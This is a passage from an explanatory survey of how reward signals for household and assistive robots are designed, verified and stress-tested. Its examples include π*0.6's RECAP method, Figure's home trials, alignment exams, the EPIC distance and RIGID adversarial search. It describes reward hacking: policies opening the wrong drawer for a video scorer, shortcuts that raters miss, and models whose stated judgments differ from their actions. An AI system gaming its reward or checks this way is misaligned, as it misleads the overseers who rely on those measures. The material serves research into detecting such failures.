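A small classifier trained on 384 attempts that the simulator had labeled worked better, giving wrong-object failures below-average scores. Using it as the reward in the second set of experiments raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave practically the same result, so Robometer added little. However, the classifier covers only one task, and each new task would need its own labels. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) also report in *Robot Critics that Sweat the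 Small Stuff* that a model for judging robot images became more accurate when its training included the policy's own failures.

Luo and colleagues propose a repair that needs no labels. After each attempt, the program copies the state of the simulator at each of the eight moments shown to Robometer. It returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score them. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new images show the arm in the same pose but the drawer in its original position, so there is no apparent progress to reward. If the arm opened the middle drawer, it stays open in the new images and the score stays high.

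On the drawer task, training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as the completion signal. In the stacking placement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they disappeared, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for Robometer, and the success rates were about the same. As a control for the second rendering, the researchers also trained on images re-rendered without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures increased as before.

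A simpler rule is to give no reward if any object not named in the instruction has moved. The researchers tried this with a tolerance of 1 mm, and successes fell from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. The arm nearly always nudges another drawer while opening the right one. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, it had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule withheld the reward from almost every success. Re-rendering removes the nudge from the images and keeps the credit for opening the middle drawer.

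The repair requires a simulator that can move objects back, so it works for policies that train in simulation and then move to a real robot, as in these experiments. A robot that learns directly in someone's kitchen has no simulated copy of the scene. Re-rendering also hides damage. If the arm knocks over a glass on its way to opening the middle drawer, the new images show the glass standing, so Robometer can't lower the score for it. Many household requests also don't name the objects that have to move. If the instruction is "clear the table", a program that follows the procedure literally would put every dish back on the table before scoring the result.

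## Folding laundry in real homes with success judged by people

A person who watched the arm open the upper drawer would have marked the attempt as a failure, however highly Robometer scored the video. The company Physical Intelligence trains robots on such human judgments. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-armed robot that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles cardboard boxes. Its policy, also called π\*0.6, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. It then practices each task, and a person marks every attempt as a success or a failure. An expert can also take over by remote control to correct a mistake. The researchers call this method RECAP.

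### One label per attempt

For an attempt that ends at step T, the reward is

r(t) = −1 for every step before T

r(T) = 0 after a success, or −C after a failure

Here C is a large constant. Each step subtracts a point, so a faster success earns more. If each step is one second, folding a shirt in 100 seconds earns −100 and folding it in 150 earns −150. With C at 50, a robot that ended the attempt after 10 seconds by dropping the shirt on the floor would earn −60, more than either success. With C at 1,000, it would earn −1,010.

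The label combines several ratings into a single yes or no. Raters check things like fold quality and placement for laundry, and damage and stable stacking for boxes, according to a later version of *π\*0.6* for the conference Robotics: Science and Systems (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026).

### A signal for every moment

People label an attempt as a success or failure at the end, even though the mistake that caused a failure may have happened much earlier. Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π\*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot gripping a portafilter (the handled basket that holds ground coffee) at the wrong angle. The problem only shows when the portafilter won't fit into the coffee machine.

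To trace the failure back to the grip, the researchers train a value function, a second model that predicts the total reward still to come from the current images and the instruction. Its training targets come straight from the recordings. If a successful attempt had 60 seconds left at some moment, the target for that moment is −60. In a failed attempt, the target is a large negative number. The model spreads its prediction over 201 possible values, and V is the average. The advantage of an action is then

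A = reward over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

The arms receive 50 commands per second, so this covers about one second. Suppose that just before the robot grips the portafilter, 90% of attempts go on to succeed, that success takes another 100 seconds, and that a failure counts as −1,000. V is then 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −190. If the robot grips the portafilter at an angle from which only half of attempts succeed, V falls to about −550 within a second. The advantage for that grip is −1 − 550 + 190 = −361, even though the failure happens a minute later. A good grip that raises the chance of success to 95% brings V to about −144, for an advantage of +45.

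The policy then learns by imitation from all the recordings, good and bad. Its input includes the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot works, the text is always positive, so the robot imitates the better parts of its own past behavior. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the new data counted as positive. The robot could already fold T-shirts and shorts but was slow, so for those items they cut the share to about 10%, which favors the fastest stretches.

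If one kind of grip makes up 20% of all recorded actions in some situation but 40% of the positive ones, the policy will use it about 40% of the time. The researchers can strengthen this effect by applying the ratio of 40 to 20 more than once. Applying it twice raises the share to 64%. Strengthening the effect too much can make the movements overly aggressive, so they relied mainly on the threshold.

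Corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes that the expert is right. The researchers acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over disrupts the attempt. The robot can also learn things from corrections that the label omits. An operator who steps in because a gripper is pulling hard on a sleeve shows the robot a gentler movement, even if no rater checks the sleeves.

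### Laundry, espresso and boxes

The researchers compared the final policies with versions of the same model that had learned each task from demonstrations but had not yet practiced it:

| Task | What counts as success | Time limit | Result of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked in the table's top right corner | 200 s | Over 90% success, 50% more items per hour |
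| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | Shirt correctly folded and on the stack | 500 s | Under 90% success, but failures about halved and output per hour more than doubled |
| Double espresso | All steps done without a critical mistake, such as a spill | 200 s | Over 90% success, failures about halved and output per hour more than doubled |
| Cardboard box | Box folded, labeled and stacked | 600 s | About 90% success at folding and at labeling, output per hour doubled after two rounds |

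On T-shirts and shorts, a version trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse than the full method, so adding the robot's own attempts to the training data helped. Two standard training methods led to far lower output with the same data.

The robot also made espresso for 13 hours, assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate maker, and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours, including 50 items it had never seen. These runs show that it can work for hours, but the success rates in the table come from tests in the settings where it had practiced, so they don't show how often it would succeed in a new home.

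### Which way the collar faces

The definition of success for ordinary T-shirts doesn't mention the collar. In a separate experiment, the researchers laid an orange T-shirt flat on the table in a position from which the policy often folded it wrongly. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot folded the shirt correctly within 200 seconds, with the collar centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

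The reward formula stayed the same, and only the definition of "success" changed. Suppose a shirt takes 95 seconds to fold with the collar down and 100 with the collar up. If both folds count as successes, the collar-down fold scores 5 points higher. Under the strict definition, it loses an extra 1,000 points, so training makes the collar-up fold more likely.

The researchers did not train a second policy on the same shirt with the looser definition, so the experiment shows that a stricter definition can remove a habit, but not that the habit would have persisted under the looser one. It is also unclear how much of the change came from the label alone. According to the main text, the robot learned entirely from its own attempts, but an appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 episodes with corrections alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones.

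### What a yes or no leaves out

The robot receives joint positions, gripper positions and images from three cameras. None of these measure force directly, and a rater can't see it. Suppose folding a shirt gently takes 120 seconds and yanking the sleeves takes 110, but yanking tears one shirt in 50. If the rater fails the torn shirts, yanking has an average reward of 0.98 × (−110) + 0.02 × (−1,000), or about −128, which is worse than the −120 for gentle folding. If the tear is hidden inside the fold and the rater misses it, yanking gets −110, which is better than gentle folding. The time penalty makes such omissions worse, because training favors any shortcut that the rater doesn't notice.

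The label also doesn't record near misses, so a cup that almost tips over counts the same as one that stays steady. The value function can recover some of this information. If wobbling cups often end in spills, its prediction should drop when a cup wobbles, even in attempts that end well. But this works only for accidents that raters count as failures.

The label also reflects a single idea of good folding. Someone decided that shirts belong in the top right corner with the collar up, but another household may want them rolled. Changing the definition is easy, but retraining the robot to meet it takes time. Training for the collar requirement alone took 1,200 attempts, which at 200 seconds each could mean up to 67 hours of robot time, and the shirt had to go back to its starting position before each one. For espresso, the team collected 414 autonomous episodes and 429 with corrections. Each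 round of training also took about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The researchers list labeling, corrections and resets as human work they would like to automate. A model that scores video could take over the labeling, but its errors would then become part of the reward.

A simple label gives the robot less to exploit than a detailed score. Popov and colleagues' arm could collect points for a brick it had merely flipped over. Under RECAP, a half-folded shirt earns nothing, and the robot loses a point for every second it spends holding it. A rater can also fail an attempt for a reason nobody foresaw, such as a shirt that ends up inside out, whereas a programmer has to anticipate the fault.

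The value function is itself a detailed score, and it may overrate a shirt that only looks folded. RECAP limits this risk by using the value function to sort actions the robot has already taken, rather than letting the policy search freely for whatever scores highest. If the policy still picks up a bad habit this way, its next attempts will fail, and retraining the value function on the labels from those attempts should correct the error, provided the rater notices the fault. The method also needs a robot that already succeeds some of the time, so it starts with demonstrations.

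### Figure's trial in 30 homes

For evidence from unfamiliar homes, the largest of these tests comes from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on September 17 that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing chores there without new training. Park Jeonghwan (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean account of Figure's results, gives the number of completed trials for each task:

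| Task | Without human-behavior data | With human-behavior data |
|---|---|---|
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

In its text, Figure gives the first total as 9%. The columns differ in whether the model had first trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human behavior. Both versions then learned each chore from the same data, which Figure had collected elsewhere. That data did not include the toys, towels and bedding used in the trials, and Figure did not adjust the model to any of the homes. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, and as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

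Such a strict rule makes the robot look less capable at tasks with many parts. If each of 14 toys had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% completion rate would mean a success rate of about 94% per toy. By the same reasoning, 62% for four towels would mean about 89% per towel. The robot may therefore be better at handling a single toy than a single towel, although it finished the towel task more often.

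The comparison is good evidence that the human-behavior data helped the robots work in new places, but much weaker evidence that they were pursuing the right objective, because both versions were judged by the same definition of success. A robot that put every toy in the basket and the resident's glasses on top would meet the condition for a tidy living room. The completion rate also combines different kinds of failure. Some of the 183 failed trials may have ended with one toy left on the floor, and others with a person stopping the robot. Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments showed that one kind of mistake can become more frequent while the success rate rises. The homes were rentals with toys and bedding that Figure had obtained for the test, so the results don't show whether a family would have liked how the robot made their bed.

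### Robots on sale in late 2026

Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, notes that 56% is still too low for everyday chores and that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Its competitor 1X is taking orders for a home robot called NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned to start US deliveries in 2026 and expand to other countries from 2027. 1X promises basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. In late October the Russian magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), described NEO as controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus robot to customers in late 2027, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands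 still a problem*, reports that its hands, durability and AI are holding it back.

Some of this hardware could supply information that π\*0.6 lacked. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control their force, so a definition of success could include a limit on how hard the robot squeezes a glass. Remote operators could also provide corrections for RECAP to learn from. But RECAP treats every correction as right, so a robot trained this way would learn to fold towels as the operator does, even if the resident folds them differently.

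## Testing a reward before the robot acts on it

A family that buys a home robot would want to know whether it shares their priorities before it handles their dishes. Watching it work is slow and covers only the situations that happen to come up. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proposes a short exam, which it compares to a driving test. The questions come from the person's own reward, and the same exam can be given to any robot.

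### What counts as aligned

A robot's policy is ε-aligned with a person if, for every state s,

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

V\*(s) is the highest average total reward that any policy could earn from state s onward by the person's scoring, and V(s) is what the robot's policy earns. In both totals, later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. The difference between V\*(s) and V(s) is the robot's regret. An ε-aligned robot has a regret of at most ε from every starting state, and it is exactly aligned when ε is zero.

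Comparing the robot's weights with the person's would fail many good robots. Suppose the woman at the lunch table again gives a weight of 1 to each dish and −1 to each reach across her face. Weights of 10 and −10 lead to the same choices, and so do many that aren't multiples of hers. The exam therefore tests choices. Let w₁ be the robot's weight on a dish and w₂ its weight on a reach, and take two situations:

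- As before, the robot can bring in six dishes with two reaches, or five dishes with none, and she prefers the five. The robot agrees with her if 5w₁ > 6w₁ + 2w₂, or −w₁ − 2w₂ > 0.
- The robot can bring in three dishes with one reach, or one dish with none. She scores these 2 and 1. The robot agrees with her if 3w₁ + w₂ > w₁, or 2w₁ + w₂ > 0.

On a graph with axes w₁ and w₂, each condition corresponds to a straight line through the origin, and only the weights on one side of the line, called a half-space, give the right answer. The aligned rewards lie where the half-spaces overlap. In this case the overlap is a wedge where the penalty for a reach is more than half the reward for one dish but less than the reward for two.

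| Robot's weights (dish, reach) | −w₁ − 2w₂ | 2w₁ + w₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −10) | 10 | 10 | Pass |
| (1, −1.9) | 2.8 | 0.1 | Pass |
| (1, −0.4) | −0.2 | 1.6 | Fail |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Fail |

The weights (1, −1.9) are further from hers than (1, −0.4) are, but they pass because they lead to the same choices as hers. The robot with no preferences might do the right thing, but only by luck, and it fails because both conditions require a value above zero.

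In general, each state s, each action a that is best for the person and each worse action b give one condition:

w·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

Φ(s, a) lists the discounted feature totals that follow if the robot takes action a in state s and then behaves as the person would want. Many conditions are redundant. For example, if the woman would also give up one dish to avoid three reaches, the condition is −w₁ − 3w₂ > 0, which every robot in the wedge already meets. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find redundant conditions and remove them, which keeps the exam short.

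### How many questions it takes

Brown and colleagues prove that an efficient test can verify exact alignment using any of four kinds of question. They assume that the robot acts optimally for some reward and that this reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's reward.

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed with k features |
|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | 1 |
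| Its reward for individual states | At most k |
| The total reward it expects from given states and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to |
| Which of two trajectories it ranks higher | A logarithmic number, because random questions shrink the remaining region exponentially |

When the questions are about individual rewards or expected totals, the tester works out the weights from the answers and checks them against the conditions. With two features and actions that can lead to three states, eight questions about expected totals are enough.

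No finite exam can prove exact alignment if the tester can only watch which actions the robot takes. A robot that randomly makes the wrong choice 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of answering all 20 questions correctly. The researchers therefore tried three shortcuts for choosing the states in which to observe the robot, and compared them with the exact exams on randomly generated grid maps. The exact exams, which used weights or comparisons of trajectories, had a false-positive rate of zero, meaning they passed no misaligned robots. The first shortcut followed especially informative trajectories and had a rate close to zero. The second used only the states behind the non-redundant conditions, which took fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The third used states where a wrong action has especially bad consequences, and it needed more questions as the maps grew, even when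 the reward was no more complex.

The researchers also tested a case where nobody can write down the reward. In a driving simulator, a program learned a reward from a simulated person's comparisons of trajectories and turned those comparisons into an exam. It removed duplicate and redundant questions, and those where the two options differed by less than ε. The best exams classified every reward correctly, and one had only six questions. However, the researchers determined each reward's correct classification by whether it agreed with the true reward on the full set of more than 1,000 comparisons, so these results show only that a short exam can replace a long one of the same kind.

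When the researchers supplied the comparisons themselves, the best exam was 72% accurate on a set of rewards chosen to be roughly half aligned and half misaligned. They counted a reward as aligned if one trajectory it produced looked reasonable, and they acknowledge that this check ignores situations a sensible driver would rarely reach. Increasing ε removed questions that good rewards had been failing, but beyond about 1, more of the additional rewards that passed were bad than good.

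### Two environments for an infinite family

A test for one kitchen may not cover another, where the robot faces different choices. If the tester knows the environments in advance, the robot passes only if its reward weights lie in the aligned region of every one. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to test for alignment across an infinite family, provided that all of them have the same states and the same true reward, even if the robot's actions and their effects differ.

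The tester rescales the rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the robot can either stay permanently or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. Suppose the woman rates "dishes stacked by the sink" at 0.6 and the test allows an error of 0.05. The robot should stay in that state in an environment where α is 0.55, and gamble in one where α is 0.65. A robot that does both must rate the state between 0.55 and 0.65.

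If the robot passes for every state, its regret in any environment of the family is at most 2 × 0.05/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, this bound is 1 point out of a possible 10. But the two questions are very large, because each requires the robot's choice in every state. The tester also needs to know the person's rating of every state, and can offer such gambles only in a simulator.

### What the exam takes for granted

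The biggest assumption, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, is that of shared features. They point out that a feature can be as complex as the output of a neural network, and that a robot can sometimes detect that it lacks a feature and ask for it. But if neither exam question about the dishes involves a knife, a robot that also rewards itself for carrying knives blade first would still pass, because that extra reward wouldn't affect its answers.

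The assumption that the robot acts optimally for its reward is also doubtful. Langosco and colleagues' program was trained on a correct reward and still ran past the coin. A robot's answers may differ from its actions, as with the models that judged household instructions risky and then carried them out. Explaining the right priorities to a robot that fails may not fix the problem. In *RobotValues* (2026), a test of AI models that plan for household robots, the models struggled to follow explicit instructions to prioritize a particular value when those instructions conflicted with their default preferences.

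Finally, the exact exams require a person who knows her own reward. The driving exam avoids this requirement by learning the reward from her comparisons, but it then misses whatever those comparisons leave out.

### Similar weights and good training scores

Developers often use simpler measures than an exam. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023), a paper for the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning, examines the two main kinds. One measures how similar the learned reward weights are to the true ones, usually by the angle between them. The other measures how much true reward the learned behavior earns in a given task. Both require a known true reward, so researchers mostly use them with simulated people.

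In one example, a robot drives to a goal and should keep its path both short and smooth. The person weights the two equally, at 0.5 each. Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), are equally close to these weights. Their true rewards are nevertheless different:

| Weights | Reward with the first goal | Reward with the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| True weights (0.5, 0.5) | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| Estimate (0.4, 0.6) | −5.92 | −3.56 |
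| Estimate (0.6, 0.4) | −6.36 | −3.39 |

Someone who tested only with the first goal would choose the estimate that does worse with the second. Similar weights can lead to different behavior because the best path doesn't change smoothly with the weights. A small change may leave the path unchanged or send the robot around the other side of an obstacle. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that, in the worst case, weights that are almost right can lead to an arbitrarily large loss, and that a good result in training guarantees nothing about performance on a new task.

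To find out whether this happens outside constructed examples, they compared random pairs of "true" and "estimated" weights on three robot tasks. The similarity of the weights correlated only weakly with the reward earned, at 0.41 to 0.45 on average. The correlation between rewards in training and test environments averaged 0.44 for a mobile robot and 0.48 for a driving simulation. It averaged 0.80 for a robot arm serving drinks, but ranged from −0.21 to 1 across users and environments. These results show that a good score in one environment can be weak evidence of a good score in another. They don't show how often a real learning method would mislead its developers, because the weights were random rather than learned.

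### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compare two rewards directly, without training a policy. Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It ignores differences that never change which policy is best, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding a constant. It also ignores potential shaping, which adds

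γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is a rating of states, for example by how close the robot is to the kitchen. Without discounting, a robot that moves closer and then back again gains nothing, because the second bonus cancels the first. By contrast, Popov and colleagues' arm collected its grasping reward again at every step, which could change the best behavior.

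EPIC first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are a random state, action and next state, and E averages over them. If shaping raises the rating of s, R(s, a, s′) falls, but −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the change cancels. The ratings of s′ cancel in a similar way. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of movements, and the distance is

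D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent on those movements, and 1 means they are opposites. A correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of 0.2.

The distance can reveal differences between rewards that an observer would miss by watching the robot. In one small grid world, the distance between two rewards was 0.27, even though both led to the same best route next to a cliff when every step went as planned. If the robot could slip, a detour was better under only one of the rewards.

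A small distance also limits regret. If a robot follows the best policy for the learned reward, its regret under the true reward R is at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that neither reward's best policy makes any movement more than K times as often as it appears in the chosen data. Suppose the spoon is behind the patient's head in one of every 1,000 movements in the data, but in half the movements made by the learned reward's best policy. K is then at least 500. With γ at 0.99, the factor in front of ‖R‖ · D is at least 800,000, so the guarantee is useless unless the distance D is tiny. If the data include no such movements, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee doesn't apply.

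Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this dependence. In a simulated maze, it matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it pays more than the goal. They compared it with a reward learned from comparisons of trajectories, using movements from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two:

| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True reward earned after training |
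|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked perfect on the expert's data because the expert never went near the spot. Mixing expert and random actions revealed the flaw, since the expert often got around the wall and the random actions then led away from the goal. But this doesn't always work. Tien and colleagues recorded the same kind of mixture for the feeding robot, and the spoon still rarely ended up behind the head.

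*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC because its first step evaluates a learned reward on movements outside the reward's training data, where the values are inaccurate. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's bound covers only the best policies, whereas real training often stops short of the best. Their family of distances bounds the worst-case regret for any pair of policies, from above and below. But these distances depend on how the environment responds to the robot's actions, so they don't automatically carry over to a different home. All these measures also require the true reward or a good stand-in for it, which a household rarely has.

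### How a small error hides a large loss

Most developers check a learned reward by its average error on recorded data. Skalse and colleagues note that this only shows the reward is accurate on similar data, but optimizing the reward changes the situations the robot encounters.

In the feeding example, the learned reward is off by 40 points when the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth. Suppose it is correct everywhere else. The average error is 0.04 if one recorded moment in 1,000 shows the spoon in that position, and 0.00004 if one in a million does. In both cases the trained robot holds the spoon there and loses 20 points of true reward per step. So however low the developer sets the limit on average error, some set of recordings will meet it and still allow the same regret.

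A low average error again guarantees a limit on regret if the recordings cover everything the robot could do. Suppose every possible situation makes up at least one in 1,000 of the recorded moments. If the average error is 0.001, the error in any single situation is at most 1. The learned reward can then underrate the best behavior by at most 1 point per step and overrate the robot's behavior by at most 1, so the regret is at most 2 points per step. This guarantee is hard to get in a home. With a million possible situations, the rarest makes up at most one in a million of the recorded moments, so the same guarantee would require an average error of 0.000001 or less.

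Two analyses of language models reach the same conclusion in a more general form. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), the limit on the loss combines the error on the training data with a factor for how far the new policy moves from that data. The result requires that the policy never do anything with zero probability in the data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a similar limit, in which this factor can be arbitrarily large even when the error is bounded. Its remedy is to label outputs that cover what training on the flawed reward would produce, what training on the true reward would produce, and the range in between. For a robot, this would mean labeling the new policy's own attempts as well as a caregiver's.

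### Comparing rankings with a person's

Unlike EPIC, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient requires no true reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, have a person rank a set of recordings and then rank the same recordings by their total reward. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement. Like EPIC, the coefficient does not change when the reward is multiplied by a positive constant. Potential shaping does not change it either, provided the behaviors in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

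A car might score 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. They would agree with the reward on the other five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient would be the same if the only disagreement were between two almost equally good trips, so developers should check which pairs disagree as well as the coefficient.

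Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning tested the coefficient on a small grid world, where a program has to find water before it can eat. They saw a ranking of 12 recordings and chose which of two rewards would train the better policy. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% with an additional chart of the rankings. They also found the choice less demanding with the added information. However, the ranking came from the task's own score instead of a human expert, and the participants did not have to write a reward.

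Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a second study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, in which they asked 11 other practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. One of the researchers had judged pairs of video clips as the expert. All participants saw the total reward of each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five participants. With such small groups, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The coefficient didn't save much work, since participants who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

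The researchers therefore also trained rewards to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient, which limits the influence of answers that contradict the rest. On the moon lander, these rewards led to successful landings 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual method based on the Bradley-Terry model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Testing a reward trained this way requires separate recordings, because a high coefficient on its training data shows only that the training worked.

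Even on new recordings, a high coefficient can be misleading. If there are no ties, the coefficient σ equals twice the share of pairs ordered correctly, minus 1. Tien and colleagues' best scratching reward ordered 92.8% of new pairs correctly, so its coefficient would be about 0.86, yet the robot trained on it almost never scratched the itch. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking recordings of clearly different behavior, such as recordings from policies partly trained on different rewards. Like Luo and colleagues' check on initial rollouts, this doesn't test behavior missing from the recordings.

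*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of judging robot behavior and finds that the easier a judgment is to obtain, the less a high score usually reveals about the task. It describes three ways to test such a method: comparing it with human labels, training a policy on it, or deliberately searching for behavior that it scores wrongly. Only the third is meant to find scoring errors before a policy exploits them.

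## Searching for human movements that make an assistive robot fail

A robot that loads a dishwasher can practice in many kitchens, and the plates stay where they are until it moves them. But when a robot scratches someone's arm, the person shifts in her chair, reaches out or pulls away. Each movement changes what the robot senses and therefore what it does next, and she reacts in turn. Within seconds they can end up in a situation that never occurred in training, even in a familiar room and with a good reward.

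The usual stress test for a learned policy looks for the smallest change in its input that makes it fail. For an assistive robot, this means changing the person's movements. A robot that copes well with large, ordinary movements may still fail on an odd sequence of twitches, but nobody moves like that, so the failure is poor evidence of how the robot performs in daily use. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, therefore search for movements that are both natural and harmful, using a method they call RIGID.

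### A simulated person who works against the robot

RIGID keeps the robot's policy fixed and trains a simulated person, the adversary, to make it fail:

π̃ = argmax over π′ of [−R(π′) − λ · D(π′, π_H)]

Here π′ is a possible behavior for the simulated person, and R(π′) is the average total reward when the robot works with a person who behaves that way. The original simulated person, with whom the robot trained, follows π_H, and D measures how far π′ departs from π_H. The weight λ sets how much naturalness counts.

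To estimate D, the researchers train a discriminator, a neural network that learns to output −1 for the original person's movements and +1 for the adversary's. If a movement has probability p under the original and q under the adversary, the best possible output is (q − p)/(q + p). Each of the adversary's movements gets a penalty equal to the square of the discriminator's output, and D is the average penalty. A movement that is equally common in both gets no penalty. One that the adversary makes three times as often as the original person gets an output of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.25, and one that the original person never makes gets a penalty of 1.

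An invented example shows the effect of λ. The last three columns give the adversary's score, the reward lost minus λ times the penalty:

| Movement | Reward lost | Penalty | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rests her arm as usual | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches toward the robot | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Flails | 5 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 | −4 |

With λ at 0, the adversary learns to flail, and with λ at 10 it behaves like the original person. The setting in between produces the reach, which a developer would want to know about. Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so RIGID tries many:

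1. The researchers train a simulated person and a robot together, keep the person, and train a new robot policy to assist her.
2. They record 40 attempts of 15 seconds each, ten minutes in total, as examples of natural movement.
3. For one value of λ, they train the adversary and the discriminator in alternation.
4. They plot the result as a point. Its horizontal position is its naturalness, the share of the adversary's movements that the discriminator attributes to the original person. Its vertical position is a failure score, which is 0 for a total reward of −200 or better and 1 for −1,400 or worse.
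5. They repeat this for values of λ from 0.00001 to 10, then add more values where naturalness jumped the most.
6. They connect the outermost points, which gives the natural-adversarial frontier, and compute the area under it.

One frontier takes 54 training runs and about 650 hours of processor-core time.

### Reading a frontier

Suppose two robots have these frontiers:

| Naturalness | Failure score, robot A | Failure score, robot B |
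|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the left of the plot, both robots fail with a person who thrashes about, which is not a major concern. Further right, robot B recovers as soon as the movements look somewhat natural, but robot A still scores 0.7 (a total reward of −1,040) with movements that the discriminator classifies as the original person's 80% of the time. When straight lines connect the points, the areas under the curves are 0.76 for A and 0.34 for B, and a smaller area means a more robust robot.

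A robot that scored 0.34 with every kind of movement would have the same area under the curve as B, but it would do worse than B with people who move normally. He and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the whole curve rather than the area alone.

### Scratching an itch

The researchers tested RIGID on the scratching task from Assistive Gym, with the itch at one of two fixed points on the arm. A robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the person it had trained with. Yet the search found many failures at naturalness values between 0.4 and 0.8. In some of the recorded failures, the robot hit the person's head.

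They also tried two existing methods meant to make robots more robust. One trains the robot with three simulated people instead of one. The other, PALM, trains with a wider range of behavior and learns a compact description of how each person moves. Finally, they picked the adversaries with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 that caused the worst failures, and continued training the ordinary robot with these mixed in at a rate of 15%.

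| Training | Area under the frontier | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| Ordinary, then retrained on the failures | 0.473 | 100% |

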